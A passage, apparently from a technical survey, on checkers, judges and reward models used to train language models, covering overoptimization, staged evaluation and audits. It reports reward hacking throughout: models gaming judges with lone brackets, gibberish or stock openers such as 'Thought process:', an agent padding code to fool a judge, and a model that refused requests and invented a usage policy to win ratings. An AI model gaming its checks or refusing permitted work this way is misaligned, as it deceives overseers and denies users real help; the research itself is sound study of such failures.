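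The formula holds if the machines divide their time between programs in proportion to π. If each machine instead draws a new program whenever it finishes the last, the finished programs match π in the long run, whether they are fast or slow. A bias can still arise because slow programs hit the time limit more often or finish too late for an update, but the correction may be too strong or too weak for that bias. In the experiment, the correction led the agent to slower and better programs, such as ones using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Average running times still fell during training.

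Fast programs aren't always a mistake, since whoever runs the agent has to pay for the time. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, make reward per unit of time the goal. If a program earns reward r in time δ, they train on

adjusted reward = r − kδ

where k is an estimate of the best reward per minute that the agent could be earning. The term kδ is what the agent gives up by spending its time on this program.

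Suppose program A earns 10 points in 10 minutes and program B earns 6 points in 4 minutes. With k = 0, A has the higher adjusted reward. A earns 1 point per minute, so k becomes 1, and the adjusted rewards are then 0 for A and 2 for B. B now leads and earns 1.5 points per minute, so k becomes 1.5. The adjusted rewards are then −5 for A and 0 for B, so B stays ahead and k stops changing. Tian and Yang prove that, in a simplified setting, repeating these steps leads to the best possible rate if each estimate is exact, and close to it if the errors are small.

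Penalizing run time creates an incentive to fail fast. A program that crashes on its first line takes almost no time, so it can get a higher adjusted reward than an honest attempt that runs for an hour. Tian and Yang therefore penalize every failed program as if it had run for the full time limit, then subtract another 10 points.

With the same time budget, their 4-billion-parameter agent scored an average of 19.2% better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the 22 real competitions, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. On a version of Si and colleagues' pretraining problem, it got 85.7% further below the target loss of 3.28 than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The difference in loss is small. If ordinary reinforcement learning had reached 3.270, for example, their agent would have reached about 3.261.

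In one example, ordinary training produced a gradient-boosting program that took 13 seconds, while the new method produced a logistic regression that took 5 seconds and predicted better. In the earlier study, logistic regression was the fast but worse solution that training could settle on, so speed is a poor guide to quality. Including running time in the training objective makes sense if someone will run the agent's programs repeatedly on a fixed budget. A researcher who wants the single best method, regardless of running time, would do better with corrections that keep running time out of the reward.

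### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Most bad candidates fail in obvious ways, so an evaluator can start with a small test and run the full one only on candidates that pass. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for improving algorithms, works this way. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores the results, and the better programs go into later prompts. The evaluator first runs each new program on a small scale to expose faults, then gives it increasingly hard tests, and drops it as soon as its results aren't promising.

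Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, written for AlphaEvolve users, divides tests into three tiers: whether the code runs safely, whether it gives correct results, and how well it performs. A program that fails the first tier gets a score such as −10,000, and AlphaEvolve ignores that program. In the second tier, a program that passes four of five tests should get partial credit, because it may need only a small repair.

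When a system makes better proposals, it needs fewer of them and can use more compute to check each one. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of proposals, and each check could take at most 20 minutes on one CPU. AlphaEvolve needs thousands, which according to Novikov and colleagues makes it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on each. The total is about the same, since a million checks of 20 minutes take about 333,000 hours and 3,000 checks of 100 hours take 300,000. The longer checks may run on more expensive hardware, though.

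How much a cheap test saves depends on which candidates it lets through. Suppose it costs a share c of the full check and passes a share a of all candidates, including a share t of the good ones. If generating candidates costs almost nothing, the same budget finds

t / (c + a)

times as many good candidates as running the full check on everything. With c = 0.01, a = 0.1 and t = 0.6, that is 5.5 times as many, even though the cheap test throws away 40% of the good candidates. If the test has nothing to do with quality, it passes good and bad candidates equally often, so t is also 0.1 and the budget finds 9% fewer good candidates than with no cheap test at all.

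### When the cheap test ranks candidates wrongly

Chip design shows how easily a reasonable test can turn out to be useless. Designers must decide where to put a chip's large blocks, and most automatic methods try to minimize the estimated total wire length, which takes seconds to calculate. But the chip's real speed depends on later steps, when other tools place the small components, distribute the clock signal and route every wire.

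Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, took 20 layouts for each of ten circuits through the whole process. After each step, they ranked the layouts by the measurements available and compared that ranking with the final ranking by timing (how far the slowest signal misses its deadline). A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

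| Measured after | Average rank correlation with final timing | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Placement: wire length | −0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Placement: estimated timing | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Clock distribution | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Rough routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Full process | 1 | 3.7 |

Wire length takes almost no time to compute, but it carries almost no information about final timing. The estimate after clock distribution is unreliable, with correlations from 0.83 on one circuit to −0.31 on another. After rough routing, which plans the wires' approximate paths, the correlation never fell below 0.78. If a designer screened every layout at that stage and finished only the best tenth, the average layout would take 0.55 hours instead of 3.7. The same computing time would cover 6.7 times as many layouts, so screening would be worthwhile if it kept more than about 15% of the best ones. A test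 with a correlation of 0.86 should keep far more than that.

All 20 layouts for a circuit came from one program with different settings, so their wire lengths may have been too similar to be informative. But Chen and Han cite *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024), which compared six AI methods on 20 circuits and also found almost no correlation (−0.08) between wire length and timing. It describes a layout for one processor that had a shorter total wire length but worse timing. The layout did not shorten the few paths that set the chip's speed.

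*See it to Place it* (2026) defends wire length on the grounds that longer wires have more resistance and capacitance, which cause delay and use power. It also argues that final measurements mix the quality of a layout with choices made by later tools. The physics is right, but an optimiser can reduce total wire length without shortening the critical paths. Early estimates of wire length don't reliably predict the final length either. In *EGGPlacer* (2026), the estimated length of the wires between large blocks had a rank correlation of −0.47 with the length after routing, across four versions of one method. An estimate that takes more computation, made after placing the small components, reached about 0.52.

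Chen and Han also trained a neural network to predict timing from the layout alone. It put about 57% of pairs of layouts in the right order when trained on timing estimates made at placement, and about 66% when trained on the results of rough routing. A learned checker can save a great deal of computing, but its training labels have to come from an accurate check.

### Laboratory tests

Biologists use staged evaluation too, with the laboratory as the last stage. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins. One test asked for small proteins that bind to a given target, a common starting point for a drug. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026),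 a Chinese news report on the preprint, 35 of the 322 designs that reached the laboratory (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets.

RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. Those were separate experiments, so they don't show which model is better. OpenAI also reported a computer-based benchmark, on which its latest internal model passed 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, but nobody has reported laboratory results for those designs. In an earlier project with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI described computer evaluations of protein models as "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether better scores make a model more useful in practice.

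Designs succeed more often when less of the protein has to change. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and similar proteins. In one set, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound to their targets, and in another, 179 of 272 (66%) did.

A success rate can also differ greatly depending on whether it counts targets or individual designs. Anthropic had its Claude models design proteins for 16 targets without human help and sent 30 designs per target to two outside laboratories. Claude found a binder for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. If each design had a 10.9% chance of binding, 30 designs would include at least one binder 97% of the time. Each campaign took 24 to 48 hours, or 48 to 96 minutes per design, so production time was no longer negligible.

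Training directly on laboratory results would be slow. If each GRPO group consisted of eight designs for one target, and 10.9% of designs succeeded, 40% of groups would contain no binder and provide no learning signal. Automation allows more tests, but still far fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning uses. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), a language model proposed recipes for making a protein, and an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. Scientific American reports more than 36,000 tests in two months and a cost reduction of about 40%. At that rate, roughly 600 tests a day, the 5.3 million checks used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take about 25 years.

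The results may not apply widely either. The project optimised recipes for a single protein, and The Decoder points out that a test with 12 others produced detectable amounts of only six. Using one convenient protein, like using a tiny data set, makes the experiment affordable, but the findings may hold only for that protein.

### Predicting the result

A language model that could predict an experiment's outcome would make many experiments unnecessary. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas, labeled to show which idea in each pair had worked better, and let it look up related papers. On new ideas, it picked the better one 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

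*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five newer models to predict the size of each effect as well as its direction. Models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight Kaggle competitions, then implemented and ran them. Each predictor received the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the code change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that the real outcomes explained 49% of the variation in them. The worst, Kimi K3, got 69% of the directions right and had an R² of 0.13.

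All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted 1.2 and the worst 0.5. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for the task of spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

These figures may be higher than a researcher would see in practice. Bansal and colleagues asked that half the changes make the score worse, to get a wide range of outcomes. A model can probably tell a harmful change from a helpful one more easily than rank several changes that are all meant to help.

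Even so, a predictor this accurate could save a lot of computing. Under a simple model in which outcomes follow a bell curve, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea a predictor ranks highest achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain, or 70% for an R² of 0.49. With ten ideas, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked idea would be about 1.08 above it. Without a predictor, a researcher would have to run four or five randomly chosen ideas and keep the best to do as well. If each run took 200 GPU-minutes, running only the top-ranked idea would save about 10 to 13 GPU-hours.

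The prediction saves work by helping to choose which experiment to run. The experiment is still run, so a wrong prediction wastes one run. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* also proposes using its predictor as a reward model. A model trained this way could learn to propose ideas that only look successful to the predictor, and no experiment would be run to catch them.

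## What is lost when a learned checker replaces a costly one?

Developers used reward models in place of human judges before the term RLVR existed. Human judgement is too expensive to collect for every rollout, so developers ask people to compare only a sample of answer pairs and train the reward model on their choices.

A reward model gives each answer a number, r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

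P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time.

### Optimising against predicted preferences

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer pushes these scores as high as possible. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. The team used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a small model's scores and used the large model's scores as the measure of true quality.

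They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Under both methods true quality rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's scores went on rising. These formulas fit the true reward R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

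| Answers sampled (n) | Distance (d) | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, or about 150 samples. Sampling 400 times as many answers loses a third of that gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

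One test question was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, the small model's highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", which the large model also scored well. With 100 samples, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which the small model scored much higher than the sponge and the large model scored much lower. Results on single questions are erratic, though. With 30,000 samples, the top answer was a pothole, which the large model scored slightly above the sponge.

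Gao and colleagues describe two effects behind the curve. The first is that choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to favor answers whose scores are too high by chance. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow independent bell curves, only half of the apparent gain is real. This effect shrinks the gain but can't reverse it. The decline probably comes from the second effect, which is that the reward model scores answers less accurately when they are unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

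According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for this curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

Later work has also clarified how much more labels help. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing, but they had no clean formula for what happened above that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a distance limit K = d², the best achievable gain grows roughly as

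√min(ln M, K)

Ignoring constants, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion (1,000^4). The formula also implies that the distance limit should grow only with the logarithm of M. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest reward model's peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. The tests used best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, not full training runs.

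### A more accurate judge with a worse result

A learned checker may be useful even for mathematics problems with known answers, because rules for matching answers reject many correct ones. A rule may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based matchers on four sets of mathematics problems. Over 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but the rules rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on a particularly hard set. They rejected more when the answering model was stronger, because strong models solve problems whose answers can take many forms. On general science questions, they rejected over 40% of right answers.

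The team then added a small language model to judge only the answers the rules had rejected. It could accept right answers the rules had missed, but it could also let in wrong ones. They used this combination to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The table gives the judges' accuracy on answers the rules had rejected, and the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks at its best point.

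| Checker during training | Right answers the judge recovered | Share of its acceptances that were right | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 41.0 |
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules, then an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 49% | 68% | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same judge after fine-tuning | 62% | 73% | 55.6 |

The untuned judge added 2.3 points for 25.7% more training time, and more training with rules alone did not close the gap. Fine-tuning improved the judge on both measures, but most of the gain disappeared. After about 450 updates, the training reward rose sharply while the reference reward from GPT-4o fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, and the fine-tuned judge accepted both. On a second set of problems, using this judge lowered the benchmark average from 58.7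 to 55.5.

### Why accuracy on a fixed set doesn't carry over

Training can make an answer common even if it is rare in the test set. Suppose one answer in 10,000 in a test set is a lone bracket, and a judge wrongly accepts every bracket. Correcting the flaw would raise the judge's measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, too little for a developer comparing judges to notice. At the same rate, a training run with 1,024 rollouts per step would produce a bracket about once every ten steps. If the other seven attempts in its group of eight fail, GRPO gives the bracket an advantage of +2.6, the highest possible in a group that size. The model then writes more brackets, and the judge rewards each one.

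Accuracy weights each kind of answer by how often it appears in the test set. Training depends much more on the worst kind of answer that the judge accepts and the model can find. Huang and colleagues tested whether judges accept bad answers by giving them fake answers to 471 problems. The table shows how often four of the judges accepted three kinds of fake.

| Judge | Output | Misleading opening | Empty symbol | Gibberish |
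|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B judge | Reasoning, then verdict | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same judge, fine-tuned | Reasoning, then verdict | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-Verifier | Reasoning, then verdict | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify, 3B | Verdict only | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The untuned judge was also easy to fool, although the model in training never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect the model wasn't strong enough to find it. If so, a training run without reward hacking is poor evidence that the judge is safe to use with a stronger model.

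They give two reasons why xVerify resisted better. A judge that reasons before its verdict produces text that a fake answer can steer, for example by opening with a claim that an AI assistant knows the answer is correct. Training a judge only to separate right from wrong may also teach it to ignore style, whereas learning to write explanations gives it more irrelevant patterns to pick up. In a training run with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, with no late collapse. However, xVerify had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

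Creative writing provides some support for judges that give only a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained verdict-only judges and judges that reasoned first to predict the preferences of a 32-billion-parameter reference model. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but writing models trained with verdict-only judges did better in seven of eight matched comparisons. When judges and writers both had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. Partly trained reasoning judges sometimes produced better writers than fully trained, more accurate ones. But the reference model was also a verdict-only judge, which may have biased the results toward verdict-only judges, and a small follow-up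 with another reference was inconclusive.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training with verdict-only judges of up to 14 billion parameters led to reward hacking, while training with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced an 8-billion-parameter model that the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated very highly. The model earned those ratings by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate, which fooled both judges. On a public creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

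The reasoning judge in that study had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning, and the good ratings depended on this. It may have copied the reference judge closely enough to inherit its weaknesses. If so, a model that fools one would also fool the other, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the problem. These studies don't settle whether judges should reason. The case for verdict-only judges is strongest for the task Huang and colleagues studied, comparing a short answer with a key.

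### Short strings that earn a reward

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even simpler weakness, found when a training run collapsed. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-72B, was comparing each response with a reference answer. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept accepting.

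The team tried ten such strings on a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time and a lone colon 49% of the time. GPT-4o accepted them 29% and 5% of the time. Claude 4 accepted each of the ten strings at most 4.1% of the time. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority of several votes did not reliably help, and larger judges were often easier to fool.

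In Huang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of empty symbols. Differences in the prompts may explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues found that judges were much harder to fool when the prompt left out the question and showed only the response and the reference answer. Huang and colleagues describe adding the question to the prompt for judges trained to check answers, but do not describe doing so for general models. Part of their fine-tuned judge's extra weakness may therefore come from its prompt, although xVerify resisted the attacks even with the question included.

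As a defence, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, cut each off after its first sentence and labelled the fragments as wrong. They didn't need to check the fragments against a reference, because an opening sentence almost never answers the question. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained new judges. The new judges almost never accepted any of the ten strings, none of which appeared among the fragments, and the 7-billion-parameter version agreed closely with human verdicts on real answers. However, a 32-billion-parameter version still accepted a lone comma about 5% of the time on one set of open-ended questions. The defence also covers only one family of tricks, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases from the end of a solution, such as claims of a successful self-check, could fool judges too.

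### Five separate losses

A positive verdict no longer comes with a guarantee. When Lean accepts a proof, it has checked every step, and when a program passes a test, the computer has run it. A learned checker accepts an answer because it resembles answers that were right. In Huang and colleagues' study, about a third of the answers that the rules rejected and the untuned judge accepted were wrong, even before training began. The judge was still worth using, but its acceptance was much weaker evidence that an answer was right than acceptance by the rules.

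Learned checkers also lose accuracy on answers unlike their training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model is trained on outputs from the initial language model, most of which deserve low scores. Its training data includes few very good answers, so its scores become less reliable as the language model improves. This may also be why the predictor of Lean's verdicts accepted more and more invalid proofs over a training run.

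A learned checker is harder to keep independent of the model being trained. It reads text that the model wrote, so the wording can influence its verdict. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complex code into its submissions until the model judging them gave false approvals. A judge and an agent trained on similar data may also share the same misconceptions, in which case the judge would accept the resulting errors even if the agent had not learned to exploit it.

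A checker can be stable on ordinary answers and fail once a model optimises against it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program could compute every answer's true score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why access-control rules had allowed or blocked a request, given ten features such as the user's role. One imperfect checker rewarded explanations that cited enough features to determine the decision, a test that an explanation can always pass by citing nearly everything. By the end of training, explanations cited about eight features when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the model was trained on the true score instead, that score rose to 0.871.

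Training can amplify a checker's errors, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to produce more of them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, simulated this with a checker that accepted all right answers and some wrong ones. The checker's reward rose in every case, but the effect on correctness varied with the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness rose. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

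Once the reference checker no longer runs, the developer may not notice any of this. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, response, reward and parameter. Two versions of a task can have identical rewards even though every accepted answer is right in one version and half are wrong in the other. Training proceeds identically in both, so an alarm based on the record must go off equally often. The proof assumes that the record contains no other information about correctness. A developer who opens the log and sees pages of brackets adds such information, but recognizing a subtle error in a medical answer would take an expert.

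Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed the problem in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a checker model judged whether the trained model's response met each one. Three stronger models from different companies judged the same criteria as a reference. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical checker, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the trained model had newly gained credit for early in training, and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so it did not show this decline.

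### The case for learned checkers

These losses matter less if the alternative is an exact check that is easy to run but measures the wrong thing. Arunkumar and colleagues tested one checker that looked only at whether the explanation gave the right decision, allow or block. The model already got the decision right, so every rollout in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of 150 steps provided no learning signal. A language model that judged the cited features did about as well as the exact program for checking explanations, so it was more useful than the decision check even though it could make mistakes.

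A learned checker can also give finer scores than pass or fail. SWE-RM, for example, could rank patches that had all failed their tests.

For many tasks, no program can judge the answer and experts can judge only a sample. The quality of an answer about treating a disease may depend on its accuracy, completeness and safety, which string matching cannot check. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the medical model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training. The three reference judges rejected only 15% to 21% of newly credited criteria, and this share showed no upward trend. A developer who refused to use learned checkers would have had no comparable training signal.

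Recovering right answers that rules reject may become more valuable as models improve, because rules reject more of the answers that only strong models can produce. Adding an untuned judge raised the trained model's score by 3.6 points on the science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of right answers, and by 2.3 points in mathematics.

The reference isn't perfect either. Raychev and colleagues used a large model as a stand-in for readers, but it agreed with votes on Reddit stories 79% of the time, and those votes were a rough measure of good writing. In Gao and colleagues' curves, optimizing against even a small reward model produces real gains before the peak. The developer has to stop optimizing in time or move the peak further away.

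### Retraining on fresh verdicts

The most direct remedy is to collect new answers from the current model, run the reference checker on them and retrain the learned checker on the results. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, a system for web-browsing agents that trains its reward model on the agent's recent attempts, so the reward model learns about the answers it now has to judge.

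Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final true reward increases by

βd ln k

With β = 0.2 and d = 10, two stages add 1.4 to the reward of a single stage. Adding another 1.4 takes four stages in total, and the next 1.4 takes eight. If each stage needs the same number of new labels, each equal improvement needs twice as many new labels as the last. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, which the team didn't test. Under these assumptions, retraining doesn't reduce the errors reflected in α, so it doesn't remove the tendency to select answers whose scores are too high by chance.

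Retraining saves the most when the reference check is only moderately expensive. If people provide the verdicts, each retraining stage has to wait for them. *RLHF Deciphered* calls the approach effective but expensive and time-consuming.

### Combining checkers

Several reward models can score the same answer, and the developer can lower the reward when they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents such ensembles as a practical way to reduce over-optimisation. Disagreement helps reveal errors only if the models err on different answers, but the eight judges of MATH-500 answers often accepted the same wrong ones.

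Judges of very different quality can fail in similar ways. GPT-4o-mini credited about seven times as many unmet criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of these mistakes, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In others, it credited something the response only implied, or a related but different claim.

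How the developer combines the verdicts also matters. Huang and colleagues accepted an answer if either the rules or the judge did, which recovers right answers that the rules reject but lets in the judge's false positives. Requiring both to accept would have blocked the brackets and gibberish but kept all of the rules' false negatives. A narrower extra check can sometimes avoid this trade-off. In *Gaia2*, adding a general check on the style of a submission stopped the agent from fooling the judge with code.

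A stronger judge reduces reward hacking but takes more compute, which reduces the savings. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning judge used 32 GPUs, as many as training the model it judged. A stronger judge also can't correct a poor rubric. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained medical and science models, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained models' answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

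### Auditing

An audit before training can find some of a checker's weaknesses with little effort. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations of known quality and measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two. The checker that looked only at the decision preferred the worse one 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The checker that rewarded citing enough features made this mistake 20.8% of the time and tended to score explanations too highly. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted how each checker would fail, but not how much damage it would do. *Gaia2* suggests a way to build such tests without an exact scorer. Its developers start from a correct sequence of actions and make changes that they know will either keep it correct or make it incorrect.

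During training, a developer can rescore some rollouts with checkers that weren't used for the rewards. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, recommends a panel of them, since a model that has really improved should pass both the training checker and the panel. The trick that Liu and colleagues found would also pass both if the panel shared the training checker's weakness, so some of the audits should use the reference checker.

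A developer can detect a common failure by checking a small sample of answers. Suppose a developer checks 100 accepted answers at each of ten points in a 250-step run, at $5 per answer, which is what it cost to have a human grade a proof. The checks would cost $5,000, while grading all 256,000 rollouts would cost $1.28 million. A rise in wrong answers from 5% to 20% of those accepted would be obvious. But if a new trick appeared in only 1% of accepted answers, a sample of 100 would include no examples of it 37% of the time.

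Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that doesn't require another judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure and the reference judges' scores peaked within 100 steps of each other. It can help researchers decide when to stop, but it doesn't identify wrong answers, and it depends on a good rubric.

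Correcting the training takes many more audits than detecting a failure. Moya and colleagues adjust each update to make the audited errors less likely, after removing any part of the adjustment that would slow the growth of the checker's reward. They tested this on a task where a small model had to replace a sequence of digits and the checker looked only at the last two. The prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. With ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

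The errors in that experiment were similar, so learning to avoid the audited ones also removed the rest. Errors in medical advice or software would vary more, so a quarter of them might not represent the others. At $5 per audit, checking a quarter of 256,000 accepted answers would cost $320,000, 64 times the price of the audits that would detect a common failure.

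## Can more training make up for a checker's errors?

Auditing enough answers to correct a checker's errors can cost more than the checker saves. A developer could instead leave the errors in and train for longer. That can work when the errors are random, but it often fails when they follow a pattern that the model can learn.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, and it makes these mistakes at random. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

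f + J × r, where J = 1 − f − m

Suppose a checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of right ones. If f is 0.2 and m is 0.1, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.2 and right ones receive 0.9. The difference is Youden's J, or 1 − f − m, which is 0.7 here and would be 1 with a perfect checker. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the f common to all answers but keeps this difference, so the average update still points towards right answers. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

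Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled a whole GRPO training run mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero whenever J is positive and rises towards one whenever J is negative. Errors that don't change the sign of J affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipped some of the test verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives its score after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

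| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether a model trained with errors eventually catches up. Their theory predicts that it won't if the developer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution. The penalty then balances the weakened signal before the model has learned everything it could.

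Some models also tolerate random errors much better than others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with no flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

### When a cheaper, noisier checker pays

A simplified calculation shows how accurate a cheap replacement has to be. It assumes that half of all attempts are right, that the checker makes both kinds of error equally often, and that its errors are independent. Half the rewards are then 1 whatever the error rate, so the random variation in the updates is the same as with a perfect checker, but the signal is only J times as large. Averaging over n rollouts reduces the variation by a factor of √n, so the developer needs 1/J² times as many rollouts to get an equally clear signal, or four times as many when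 J is 0.5.

A fixed budget buys rollouts in proportion to 1/(1 + ρ), so replacing the costly checker pays if

J² > (1 + ρ_cheap) / (1 + ρ_costly)

| ρ with the costly checker | ρ with the cheap one | Rollouts for the same budget | J needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.5 times as many | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.03 times as many | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 92 times as many | 0.10 |

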